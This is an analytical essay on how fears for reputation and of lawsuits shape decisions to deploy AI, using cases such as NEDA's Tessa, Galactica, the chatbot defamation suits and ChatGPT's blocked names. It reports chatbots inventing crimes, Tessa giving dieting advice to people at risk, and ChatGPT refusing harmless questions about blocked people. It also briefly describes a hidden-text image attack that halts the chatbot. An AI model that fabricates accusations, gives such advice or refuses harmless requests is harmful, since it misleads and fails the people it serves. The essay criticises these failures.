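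A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes INPO's on-site peer reviews as intrusive and comprehensive. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the operators' chief executives also meet each year in a closed session, where they see all the plants ranked from best to worst. The operators also had a financial reason to accept this scrutiny. The commentator Devanney points out that US law made them in effect one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO's success therefore can't be explained only by firms protecting a shared reputation.

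In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) directly measured the shared reputation of firms in the US chemical industry. They tracked the share prices of other firms with chemical operations over the five days following each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal and about 1.1% afterwards.

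A firm that has an accident may bear only a small part of the loss it causes. Suppose an industry has 20 firms, each worth $10 billion. Barnett and King estimate that an average accident cost the firm responsible about 1.4% of its value, which here would be $140 million. If each of the other 19 firms lost 1.1%, together they would lose $2.09 billion. The firm responsible would bear about 6% of the total loss, yet it decides how much to spend on its own safety, so the others have good reason to want a say in that decision.

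The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes, plant tours and outreach to local communities. After it began, an average accident's cost to other firms became negligible. Barnett and King found that the improvement came when the accident was at a member firm, which fits their explanation that members had become better at reassuring people. But earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. The programme seems to have reduced the reaction cost of accidents, but there is no clear evidence that it reduced direct harm. A shared reputation gives an industry a reason to improve its safety, but also its public relations, which may be cheaper. Responsible Care began without third-party checks on whether members complied, which the more successful programmes often have, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and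 Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

AI laboratories are partly in the same position as nuclear operators, because their products are similar and few customers can compare how safe they are. Most respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll distrusted the leaders of AI companies as a group. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks led the Trump administration to improvise regulation twice in one summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's. Alarm about one company may have spread to the other, although officials may also have had separate reasons to worry about each. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have since published plans for regulation. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* (2026), all three want independent testing before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance.

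But the laboratories compete much more directly than the nuclear operators did. An American utility in 1979 usually had a local monopoly and gained no customers when a distant reactor closed, whereas a chatbot user can switch to a rival in minutes. If a scandal at one laboratory drives away 1% of a competitor's users through general distrust of AI but brings it 3% more from the disgraced firm, the competitor gains users overall. It then has a reason to advertise how different it is, and little reason to help the other firm. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for AI companies as Barnett and King did for chemical firms.

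*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues from the record of nuclear power and aviation that voluntary industry bodies can make frontier AI safer. All the major laboratories except xAI already belong to one, the Frontier Model Forum, but Lawfare points out that it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. The Forum's own brief on information sharing describes a voluntary exchange that can be hindered by legal uncertainty about what companies may share. To match the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the laboratories would have to admit inspectors with experience at rival companies, and a laboratory that refused would have to lose something it needs, as a nuclear plant would lose its insurance.

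### Guarding a reputation and managing PR

Salamon (2021), in *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not*, distinguishes two ways an organisation can care about what others think of it. To guard a reputation, it picks a standard, keeps to it and tries to be known for doing so. Her example is the Lannister family in *Game of Thrones*, who always pay their debts. To manage PR, an organisation predicts which words or actions will upset people, especially journalists, and avoids those. She expects the first to go fine and the second to lead to harmful and confused decisions, because an organisation managing PR has no fixed standard to check itself against and starts to fear imagined threats.

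A charity with a chatbot might set a standard that a nurse reviews every type of answer about medication before clients can see it. Both staff and critics can check whether the charity has kept to this standard. If a critic shows that it hasn't, the charity should change something, but if it has, the charity can explain the standard to a furious critic and carry on. A charity that is managing PR has no such way to distinguish these cases, because the critic is upset in both.

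One reviewer of the essay accepted that the two procedures differ but wasn't sure that "honour" and "PR" were the best names for them. Other readers objected that a reputation, like PR, is about what other people think. One of them proposed separating three aims: having a virtue, convincing others that you have it, and getting others to approve of you. This is clearer than Salamon's distinction, because an organisation can pursue the second aim honestly or dishonestly. Another reader thought organisations might find it easier to agree about PR than about honour, because a poll could settle what the public likes but not what is right.

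Having a fixed standard protects an institution from being pushed around, but it doesn't make the standard a good one. In one of Salamon's own examples, a gentleman of 1800 fights a duel to defend his honour. He keeps to a standard that everybody knows, and somebody may die as a result. To judge whether its standard is good, an institution needs an estimate of direct harm.

Keeping a good standard also doesn't stop donors from leaving. This is the strength of the opposing argument in *You should factor optics into EV calculations* (2022), a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. One of the movement's charities had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue, and members were arguing about whether it should have considered how this would look. The post argues that it should have, because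 appearances affect who joins the movement and whether governments listen to it. Appearances are hard to predict, but so are most other factors in such decisions.

One commenter replied that the effects of appearances are hard to predict. A grand house might persuade important people to take the movement seriously, or convince them that it wastes money. People also tend to give appearances too much weight because they want to be liked. The author proposed giving appearances less weight but still counting them, and breaking the estimate into parts: how many people would hear about the decision, what share of them would think worse of the movement, and what share of those would otherwise have joined.

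This method is sometimes good enough. Suppose a charity's chatbot would be worth $380,000 after subtracting expected direct harm. The staff guess that 200,000 people will hear bad things about it, that 10% of them will think worse of the charity, and that 1% of those would otherwise have given $500 each. The expected loss is $100,000. If the 10% could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, the loss is between $30,000 and $300,000, and the charity should release the chatbot in either case. But if all three guesses could be three times too low, the loss could reach $2.7 million, and the charity can't use this estimate to decide.

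Concern for reputation is also a poor substitute for principles. The post's author suggests that committing fraud to raise money for charity might look worthwhile if one ignores the damage to the movement's image, but adds that people should obey the law regardless. That addition is essential, because a charity that avoids fraud only to protect its image has no reason to avoid it when it expects to get away with it.

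Another commenter asked where "optics" begins. If well-informed people who share an organisation's values think a purchase was bad, it may have been a bad purchase. Their criticism should be counted with the evidence about benefits and direct harm. Only reactions from people who lack the facts or have different values need to be counted separately, as reputational harm.

### Good Ventures and the many meanings of "PR"

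Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, stopped funding several small causes in 2024. According to one commenter, these causes included the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Good Ventures said that the causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, that supporting so many had overextended it, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the work. It did not claim that any of the grants did direct harm.

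In the forum discussion of *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the website LessWrong, guessed that the couple also wanted to avoid causes that might hurt their public reputation, or that were "weird" in a way that might create other problems for them. Moskovitz first called this basically right, and added that these problems also affected the movement. Work on digital minds, for instance, might lead people to think that worries about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious. He later withdrew his agreement because readers had taken him to mean only bad publicity. He called "PR risk" "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also at stake, and harder to replace than money.

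His objection is a good one, because different problems call for different remedies. A foundation facing hostile press might give anonymously, while one whose leaders spend hours defending grants could hand the decisions to someone else. Moskovitz hoped other funders would share the burden and do some of the explaining. He also gave a reason unrelated to anyone's reaction, which was that after long thought he still wasn't convinced that money for insects did more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs. Still, his readers' confusion was understandable. He had agreed with a comment about reputation, and he deliberately left out details of particular decisions because details gave people more to attack.

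There was little evidence that these causes were hurting anyone's reputation. One commenter observed that most of the movement's bad press over the previous year had been about things Good Ventures would keep funding, such as work on catastrophic risks from AI. Moskovitz answered that fewer controversial grants would still mean less criticism. Habryka argued that the unusual research had attracted some of the movement's other large donors, so cutting it could lose more support than it saved. Moskovitz doubted that those donors depended on such grants, and neither man had data to settle the question. Habryka also warned Moskovitz that showing he was vulnerable to reputational threats would make his life more unpleasant.

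Some grantees had to look for new money, and in October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again. Its reputation might still have suffered while it wasn't funding this work. Another commenter pointed out that new funders might care less about the movement's image, and that journalists would associate their projects with the movement anyway. The movement's donors were therefore in much the same position as the French cheesemakers.

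### Two charities and their chatbots

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of some articles, for about a tenth of readers on its mobile site. A label would mark the summaries as unverified. Volunteer editors objected at once and in large numbers. They feared that readers would blame Wikipedia for the AI's mistakes and that the site would lose its reputation as serious and trustworthy. The foundation paused the trial before it started and said it would not bring in such summaries without involving editors.

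The trial never ran, so nobody knew how often the summaries would have misled readers. The pause was still reasonable. Wikipedia depends on unpaid editors who can stop working whenever they like, so their anger could itself have done great harm. Their fear was also evidence of direct harm from the summaries, because they know a great deal about how articles go wrong. A short delay did little harm in comparison. The foundation could also have measured the error rate without showing readers any summaries, by asking editors to check a few hundred in private.

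In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, told the staff of its telephone helpline, who had just voted to unionise, that the helpline would close. NEDA would keep offering Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders. Many people angrily accused the charity of replacing unionised workers with a machine, which NEDA denied. At this stage the outcry was about how NEDA treated its staff and whether people in distress deserved to talk to a human being, and nobody had shown that the chatbot was dangerous.

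At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weigh herself regularly. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A NEDA official first called the story a lie, but Maxwell had screenshots and a psychologist got similar answers. NEDA took Tessa offline within about a day.

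NEDA's evidence that Tessa was safe was weaker than it seemed. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of eating disorders, researchers had found that the chatbot reduced worries about weight and shape. But they had tested a version that gave only prewritten answers, and the company that ran Tessa had since added generative AI. NEDA also said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without reporting anything similar. This was weak evidence, because people with an eating disorder may welcome diet tips and not complain about them.

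The bad advice justified withdrawing Tessa, and would have even if only one person had noticed it. The outcry alone did not. Anger about the helpline probably helped expose the fault by giving people a reason to examine the chatbot closely. It may also have made NEDA's staff quicker to dismiss a true report as one more attack. The helpline closed on schedule, which left NEDA with neither a helpline nor a chatbot.

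### Google and Meta before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but didn't offer it to the general public. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported how Google's leaders had explained this to staff. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, said the company had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. People relied on Google for correct answers, and everyone involved knew that chatbots made things up.

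Google had some reason to fear for its reputation. When it announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, although investors were also worried about competition from Microsoft. But caution had hurt Google too. Two of its leading chatbot engineers had left in 2021, frustrated that the company wouldn't release their work, and ChatGPT had taken the lead with the public. Google's restraint also hadn't kept people from using unreliable chatbots. When a company with a lot to lose holds back and one with less to lose goes ahead, fear for reputation may determine who releases a system first but do little to reduce direct harm.

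In November 2022, Meta put online a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and other technical material, and advertised that it could summarise research and write scientific articles. Scientists soon showed it producing confident-sounding nonsense, including invented papers attributed to real researchers, and warned that such text could pollute the scientific literature. Meta had told users beforehand that the model's output could be made up. The company removed the demonstration after three days.

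After withdrawing the demo, Meta left the model available for researchers to download. Casual users could no longer post embarrassing examples, but someone determined to mass-produce false papers could still have used the model. The withdrawal therefore protected Meta's reputation more than it protected science. ChatGPT appeared about two weeks later and became enormously popular, although it also tended to invent facts. OpenAI had presented it as an experiment in conversation, whereas Meta had promised help with science, where people expect false statements to be rare. The reception probably differed partly because the companies had invited people to apply different standards.

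### Reputation in a model's instructions

Developers now also have to decide whether their models should consider the company's reputation when they answer. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own conduct could cause the company. Beyond that, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. For example, if Claude would help a journalist with a critical article about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

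Without this limit, a model used by millions of people could quietly protect its maker from deserved criticism. Anthropic can still ask Claude to avoid conduct that would rightly embarrass the company. It is harder to tell whether the limit applies when a harmless answer would merely look bad in a screenshot.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, listed keeping the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm as a main aim, alongside serving users and preventing serious harm. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published in October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Protecting the company is not one of the five, although models must still stay within boundaries that OpenAI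 sets.

A model will struggle to judge reputational risk one conversation at a time. It usually can't tell whether the user is a journalist or whether anyone will share the answer, and if it refuses whatever might look bad, it will turn away many harmless requests. Its developer can consult people outside the company, compare the likely outcry with the benefit to users, and publish a rule that critics can examine. If the rule proves too strict, the developer can also find out how many harmless requests it has blocked.

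## Legal threats: when fear of a lawsuit exceeds the likely liability

The threat of a lawsuit can change an institution's deployment decision without anyone going to court, sometimes even when the case is weak. An institution that is almost sure it would win may still give in because defending itself would cost money. Damages depend largely on whether a system did harm, but legal fees depend more on how hard the other side fights, so they are a reaction cost that even a harmless system can incur.

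### What a weak claim is worth

Suppose a man says that a charity's chatbot defamed him. He has a 5% chance of winning $200,000 at trial, and a trial would cost him $20,000 and the charity $60,000. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers. If p is his chance of winning and W is the award, then:

**his expected gain from a trial = pW − his costs = $10,000 − $20,000 = −$10,000**

**the charity's expected loss = pW + its costs = $10,000 + $60,000 = $70,000**

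The claim isn't worth taking to trial, but if the charity is certain that he will do so anyway, it should pay up to $70,000 to settle. Only $10,000 of that reflects the chance that he wins. The other $60,000 is what the charity would spend on its defence.

A man who threatens to sue a charity for $200,000 may seem to be bluffing if he would lose money by going to trial. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, explain why the threat can work even when the defendant knows this. Filing a claim is cheap, and a defendant who doesn't answer it loses by default. Once the man has filed, the charity can ignore him and lose $200,000, spend $60,000 on a defence, at which point he drops the case, or pay him $50,000 to settle, which is the cheapest option.

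In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, the claimant has a 1% chance of winning $1,000, and a trial would cost him $100. Filing costs him $25 and a defence costs the defendant $200, so he can demand and get up to $200. If everyone knows a claimant will back out, he can get the defence costs but nothing for the claim itself. In the charity's case, that is $60,000 rather than $70,000.

In the model, the defendant must pay for a whole defence before the claimant gives up, but real costs come in stages. A defendant can begin with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before either side gathers evidence. If a $10,000 motion would end it, the threat is worth at most about $10,000. But Rosenberg and Shavell point out that a skilled lawyer can draft a complaint that survives such a motion. Discovery follows, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff,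 and the bills grow quickly. The rules about which complaints survive an early motion can therefore matter more to a frightened defendant than the law that decides who wins.

The result also depends on who pays the lawyers, and in England the loser generally pays for both sides. The man would then face a 95% chance of owing $80,000, and his claim would be worth −$66,000. The charity could safely refuse to settle, because it could defend itself and recover its costs when he withdrew. Suits of this kind therefore disappear from the model. Rosenberg and Shavell still don't recommend the English rule on that ground alone, because it encourages people with strong claims to sue and might increase litigation overall.

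Large defendants can also spread the cost of a defence over many suits. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine a company that faces 1,000 related weak suits. Preparing the facts common to all of them costs $20,000, and each suit adds $50, so the average defence costs only $70 and few of the suits are worth filing. The company might also fight one claimant at a loss to discourage the rest. A large AI laboratory can reuse its expert evidence about how it limits false statements, but a charity has to pay for all of that evidence to win a single case.

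### Are people too afraid of lawsuits?

Most people who threaten to sue never do it. Alyssa Vance (2021) argues in *Almost everyone should be less afraid of lawsuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that people give up too much to avoid suits that would probably never come. Anyone can make a threat in two minutes, but suing usually costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes months or years. One study found about 750,000 civil suits a year in large American counties with 75 million residents in total, or about one for every 100 people, and most of those were about car crashes or debts. Employment suits were much rarer, at about one a year for every 10,000 people. Vance, who is not a lawyer, adds that lawyers have reason to be too cautious, because clients may blame them for not warning about a lawsuit but rarely for advising against a good project.

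According to Vance, American malpractice claims total about $5 billion a year and malpractice lawyers' fees $3 billion, but one study put the cost of "defensive medicine", such as unnecessary tests that doctors order to protect themselves, at $45 billion. Claims might be much higher if doctors took fewer precautions, as one reader objected, but to pay for themselves in legal costs alone, the precautions would have to prevent another $45 billion a year in claims and fees, more than five times the present total. More likely, doctors order the tests because patients and insurers pay for them, while a doctor who is sued suffers stress and damage to his reputation, so a fear that is reasonable for him can be very wasteful for everyone else.

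Other readers thought Vance had made lawsuits sound too harmless. A defendant pays lawyers even if he wins. He may have to hand over years of private messages in discovery, and some clients will avoid anyone who has faced a suit. Counts of filed suits also leave out disputes that end in a payment before anyone files. After a car crash, for example, two insurers who know the law can often agree on a sum without going to court. The counts also reflect the precautions people already take, so they don't show how often people would sue without those precautions.

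A charity with $50,000 in the bank can't afford a $60,000 defence, however good its chances of winning. Without an insurer or a lawyer who will work for free, it has to settle, give up the project or close. Vance's point that businesses go bankrupt all the time won't reassure it. A small charity may not survive its first lawsuit, so it can't average its wins and losses over hundreds of disputes as a large company can.

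The base rates are also hard to apply to AI developers. Most people seldom make public statements about strangers, but a popular chatbot may produce thousands an hour, some of them false and damaging.

Vance's complaint that lawyers rarely estimate probabilities is easier to apply. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a lawyer explained why leading effective altruists, whose movement had received a lot of money from FTX's founder, would be wise to say nothing in public. A commenter tried to estimate what they risked by speaking. He guessed that there was at most a 10% chance of getting caught up in the litigation, which would then take about $10,000 and 25 hours. The expected loss was therefore at most $1,000 and two and a half hours, which many of them would gladly have accepted. The lawyer welcomed the attempt, but thought that public statements could also confuse the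 record and drag in blameless people. They didn't settle the matter, but they did identify which downsides they disagreed about.

### Blocked names

In early 2023, ChatGPT produced a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI agreed that April to filter out the false statements. By the middle of the year, ChatGPT was ending any conversation that included his name.

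Late in 2024, users found more blocked names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal. He had complained in print but never sued, and he said OpenAI had never contacted him. Another was Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert who had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. The Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain had no idea why his name was blocked. OpenAI called the block on "David Mayer" a glitch and removed it, but didn't explain the others. Mark Walters's name was not blocked, though he was suing OpenAI for defamation at the time.

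Ars Technica inferred that complaints about false statements led to the remaining blocks. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called this speculation, but suggested that blocking names might be the cheapest way for a company to avoid nuisance threats. If so, it is cheap because most of the burden falls on other people. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't use ChatGPT to sort a class list. An attacker could hide the name in faint type in an image and make the chatbot stop without the user knowing why. ChatGPT wouldn't answer any harmless question about Turley, including questions about his published work. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, found that ChatGPT still wouldn't answer "Who is Jonathan Turley?"

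The blocks reduced direct harm to the people on the list, since ChatGPT can't defame someone in a conversation it has ended. But they did nothing for people who hadn't complained, and they didn't apply when developers used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface. Model developers can instead test whether a model makes up claims about people, which can protect even those who have never heard of it. Before releasing *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, its developers tried to make it invent lawsuits and biographical details about private people. It refused in the vast majority of cases, and otherwise added disclaimers or gave too little detail to identify a real person, although results varied a lot by language and name.

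### Fighting and settling

Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement. A journalist named Frederick Riehl had asked it to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms, and after several failed attempts it produced a fictitious summary containing the accusation (Tedone, 2026). OpenAI moved to dismiss the case, but the court refused without explanation, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. OpenAI won only in May 2025, after discovery.

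*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the court's three independent reasons for ruling for OpenAI. Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings, knew that it made things up and didn't believe the accusation. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. OpenAI used at least six lawyers from three firms to defend the case.

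Because the early motion had failed, OpenAI had to pay for a full defence, an expense that defendants in Rosenberg and Shavell's model settle to avoid. But OpenAI can reuse the expert evidence it paid for, and other developers can cite the ruling, though its reach is limited because it comes from a trial court in Georgia. A claimant whose employer had believed the falsehood and fired him would have a much stronger case.

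Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI, Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. The role concerns how the model treats politics in general, although his complaint was about false statements concerning himself. Meta may have valued his advice, or only found the arrangement cheaper than a trial. In Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, Starbuck said he believed the result would set an example for the industry.

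In October 2025 he sued Google over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. Meta's settlement may have encouraged him, but he had first complained publicly to Google in December 2023, well before he sued Meta.

Google fought the suit, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and hadn't named anyone they had misled (Brittain, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, 2025). In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams refused in July to dismiss the case, which can now go to discovery. In Delaware, a complaint survives if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. She therefore had to credit two "admissions" that Starbuck attributed to Google's own AI, that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people its executives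 disliked. A chatbot that invents criminal records could easily have invented both admissions. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before discovery.

But Starbuck's case isn't necessarily weak. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. Starbuck says he wrote to its legal department in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over, and that Google did nothing. If the letters identified the false claims, they may help him prove that Google knew they were false. Adams also distinguished *Walters* on this point, because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

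Ignoring a complaint can therefore raise the chance of losing a lawsuit. Suppose the charity ignores a detailed warning, and this raises the man's chance of winning from 5% to 30%. A trial is now worth $40,000 to him, so he is no longer bluffing, and the charity should be willing to pay up to $120,000 to avoid it. James Keene, an author, makes a similar argument in another case against Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a judge let part of his suit proceed in September 2026. In his amended complaint in October, Keene alleges that Google's AI search summaries kept making false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, long after he had told the company they were wrong.

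More suits like these may follow. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer, discusses Delaware's unusually permissive rules and whether AI companies face many costly lawsuits. If many complaints reach discovery, weak ones will settle for more, and developers will have more reason to block names or give claimants what they want.

### A senator's complaint

Google yielded faster to a senator's complaint. On 31 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to its chief executive that Gemma, one of Google's open models, had defamed her by fabricating an accusation of sexual misconduct. Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*).

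Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended. That is a reasonable ground for restricting access, because casual users are more likely to believe a false answer. But the timing suggests that the letter prompted the decision. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) notes that developers could still use the same model through the API. The removal therefore reduced the number of people likely to see such errors but did not correct the model.

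Withdrawing the model from one website didn't satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn either, because she had wanted Google to explain why the model made such claims. Three weeks later she sent the company another letter, complaining that it had failed to respond meaningfully. Her office announced the letter in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025).

### Code of uncertain origin

Open source projects face a legal risk that is much harder to estimate. AI models learn to program from code that other people own, and they may reproduce some of it. If a volunteer submits reproduced code, the project could unknowingly infringe someone's copyright. Several projects have banned AI-written code, though legal fear influenced some bans more than others.

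The council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024. It was concerned about copyright and about quality, because AI tools can produce plausible nonsense that takes reviewers a long time to catch. It also had ethical objections, including to AI's energy use and how companies obtain training data. A court ruling that AI-written code is safe to use would remove only the copyright concern. The council said it could reconsider if someone made the case for a tool that avoided all these problems.

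NetBSD, another free operating system, adopted a narrower rule a month later. The project presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted", meaning its copyright status is unclear, and developers need written permission from the core team to add it. Clearer law might resolve this objection, but better AI wouldn't.

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, banned AI-generated code in June 2025. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly do so for a model's output. Contributors may still use AI for research and debugging if they don't submit what it writes. The maintainers expected to relax the rule as the law became clearer, and in September 2025 one of them proposed an exception for mechanical changes that involve little creativity.

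Other projects have responded to the same doubt by accepting AI-assisted work with conditions. Fedora, another version of Linux, decided in October 2025 to accept it if contributors disclose significant AI use and take responsibility for the work. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also ask contributors to label AI assistance, and require a human to make the legal certification.

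Nobody knows the chance that a project will face a suit over AI-written code. Vance notes that very few lawsuits involve open source licences like the GPL, although a lot of software uses it. But a single suit can last for years and require a defence that a volunteer project couldn't pay for. In 2003 a company called SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux. In 2010 a jury found that another company owned the copyrights SCO had been relying on, but IBM didn't settle the rest of the dispute until 2021, when it paid $14.25 million.

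The bans on AI-written code may not reduce the actual risk much, because reviewers can't reliably recognise such code and must trust contributors to admit using it. Still, NetBSD and QEMU have a better reason for caution than OpenAI had for blocking names, because a project can relax a ban at any time, but removing infringing code years later, after other people have built on it, could be very difficult. Gentoo's ban also saves its reviewers time, whether or not anyone sues.

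### Subpoenas and a threatened libel suit

Lawsuits can burden people who aren't parties to them. In 2025 OpenAI was defending a suit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure. It sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several advocacy groups that had criticised the plan, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was supporting its critics. One recipient, Encode, had filed a brief in the case, which gave OpenAI some reason to ask. Another, a small watchdog group called the Midas Project, had taken no part in the case. Both denied that Musk funded them.

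The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, later reported that the group had trouble getting insurance because of the subpoena. Nobody was claiming damages from the group, so pW was zero in the settlement formula and the whole burden came from the costs. An insurer can refuse to cover a group that it thinks is likely to run up legal bills, even if it doesn't believe the group has done anything wrong. Without insurance, the group would have to pay for its own defence against any later claim, which would make even a weak threat more effective. American rules require lawyers to avoid placing an undue burden on people they subpoena, but a recipient may need a lawyer to enforce this.

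A charity can also make the threat. In 2023 Ben Pace, who worked for the organisation that runs LessWrong, spent months investigating complaints by two former employees of Nonlinear, a small AI safety charity. Less than a week before he planned to publish, he sent Nonlinear a list of his concerns. Nonlinear said that many of the claims were false, asked for a week to assemble evidence, and threatened to sue for defamation if he didn't wait. He published on schedule in September. In December Nonlinear published a long rebuttal, with screenshots and other documents, that disputed most of his claims.

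Pace's supporters thought the threat was intimidation. They argued that if critics back down whenever someone mentions a libel suit, people who can afford lawyers will decide what everyone else gets to read. A suit would also have taken far more time and money than the alleged errors seemed to justify. Nonlinear's defenders replied that the article was itself a hostile act that could ruin a small charity's reputation among the people it depended on. They thought a court would establish the facts better than a comment section, and that Pace should have checked his claims again after the threat.

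Both sides were partly right, because Nonlinear had sent a threat and an offer of evidence together. The threat was no reason to believe or disbelieve anything in the article. The evidence was worth waiting a week for, with or without the threat, unless the delay would have put Pace's sources at risk. Pace could have granted the week and said he would still publish whatever he could support.

### When to give way

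An institution that receives a lawyer's letter about its AI system can ask whether it would make the same change if a polite stranger had reported the fault. If a charity can reproduce a false accusation that its chatbot made, it should fix the problem at once for everyone the chatbot might accuse, not only the person with a lawyer. The charity's estimate of direct harm has risen, so fixing the fault isn't a concession to the threat. Refusing in order to look tough would leave the fault in place and strengthen the next claim.

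If the charity finds no fault, it has to consider whether settling would encourage others to sue. Settling the man's weak claim for $40,000 instead of spending $60,000 on a defence saves $20,000. But if the settlement attracts one more claimant at the same price, the charity ends up $20,000 worse off than if it had fought the first claim and deterred the second. Settling is therefore cheaper only if the chance of attracting another such claim is below 50%. That may well be true for a small charity in an unusual dispute, but it is less likely for a large laboratory, whose chatbot makes mistakes about thousands of people and whose settlements make the news. A laboratory, which can also better afford a defence, therefore has more reason to fight weak claims.

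The calculation also leaves out people outside the dispute. OpenAI saved itself trouble by blocking names, but users lost access to information, and people with the same names lost part of a useful service. A developer that considers only the consequences for itself will make too many concessions of this kind, for the same reason that doctors order too many tests.

Weak claims may also benefit society by discouraging risky activity, a possibility Stone and Miceli (2013) examine in *The Impact of Frivolous Lawsuits on Deterrence*. This could apply to chatbots, because most people never learn what a chatbot has said about them and never sue, so developers pay for only a fraction of the harm. But a weak suit can cost a careful developer as much as a careless one, so it gives both a reason to offer less but little reason to take more care.

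Measures against weak claims can also hurt people with good ones. Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants bar settlement in advance, so that claimants would gain nothing by bluffing. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objected that honest claimants need settlements too. One of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples from 1985 supports him. A claimant has a 70% chance of winning $300 but would have to spend $250 on a trial, so his case is strong but not worth taking to court. He can get something only because the defendant would rather settle than pay for a defence. Someone with a true but minor complaint about a chatbot is in much the same position.

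## Trust: when safety depends on being believed

The strongest case for letting appearances govern a decision comes from institutions that can't do their work unless people believe them, and courts are the clearest example. After a road collision in 1923, magistrates in Sussex convicted a motorcyclist named McCarthy of dangerous driving. The acting clerk who withdrew with them to consider the verdict belonged to the law firm seeking damages from McCarthy over the same collision. The magistrates swore they had decided without consulting him. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), the High Court quashed the conviction anyway, because justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

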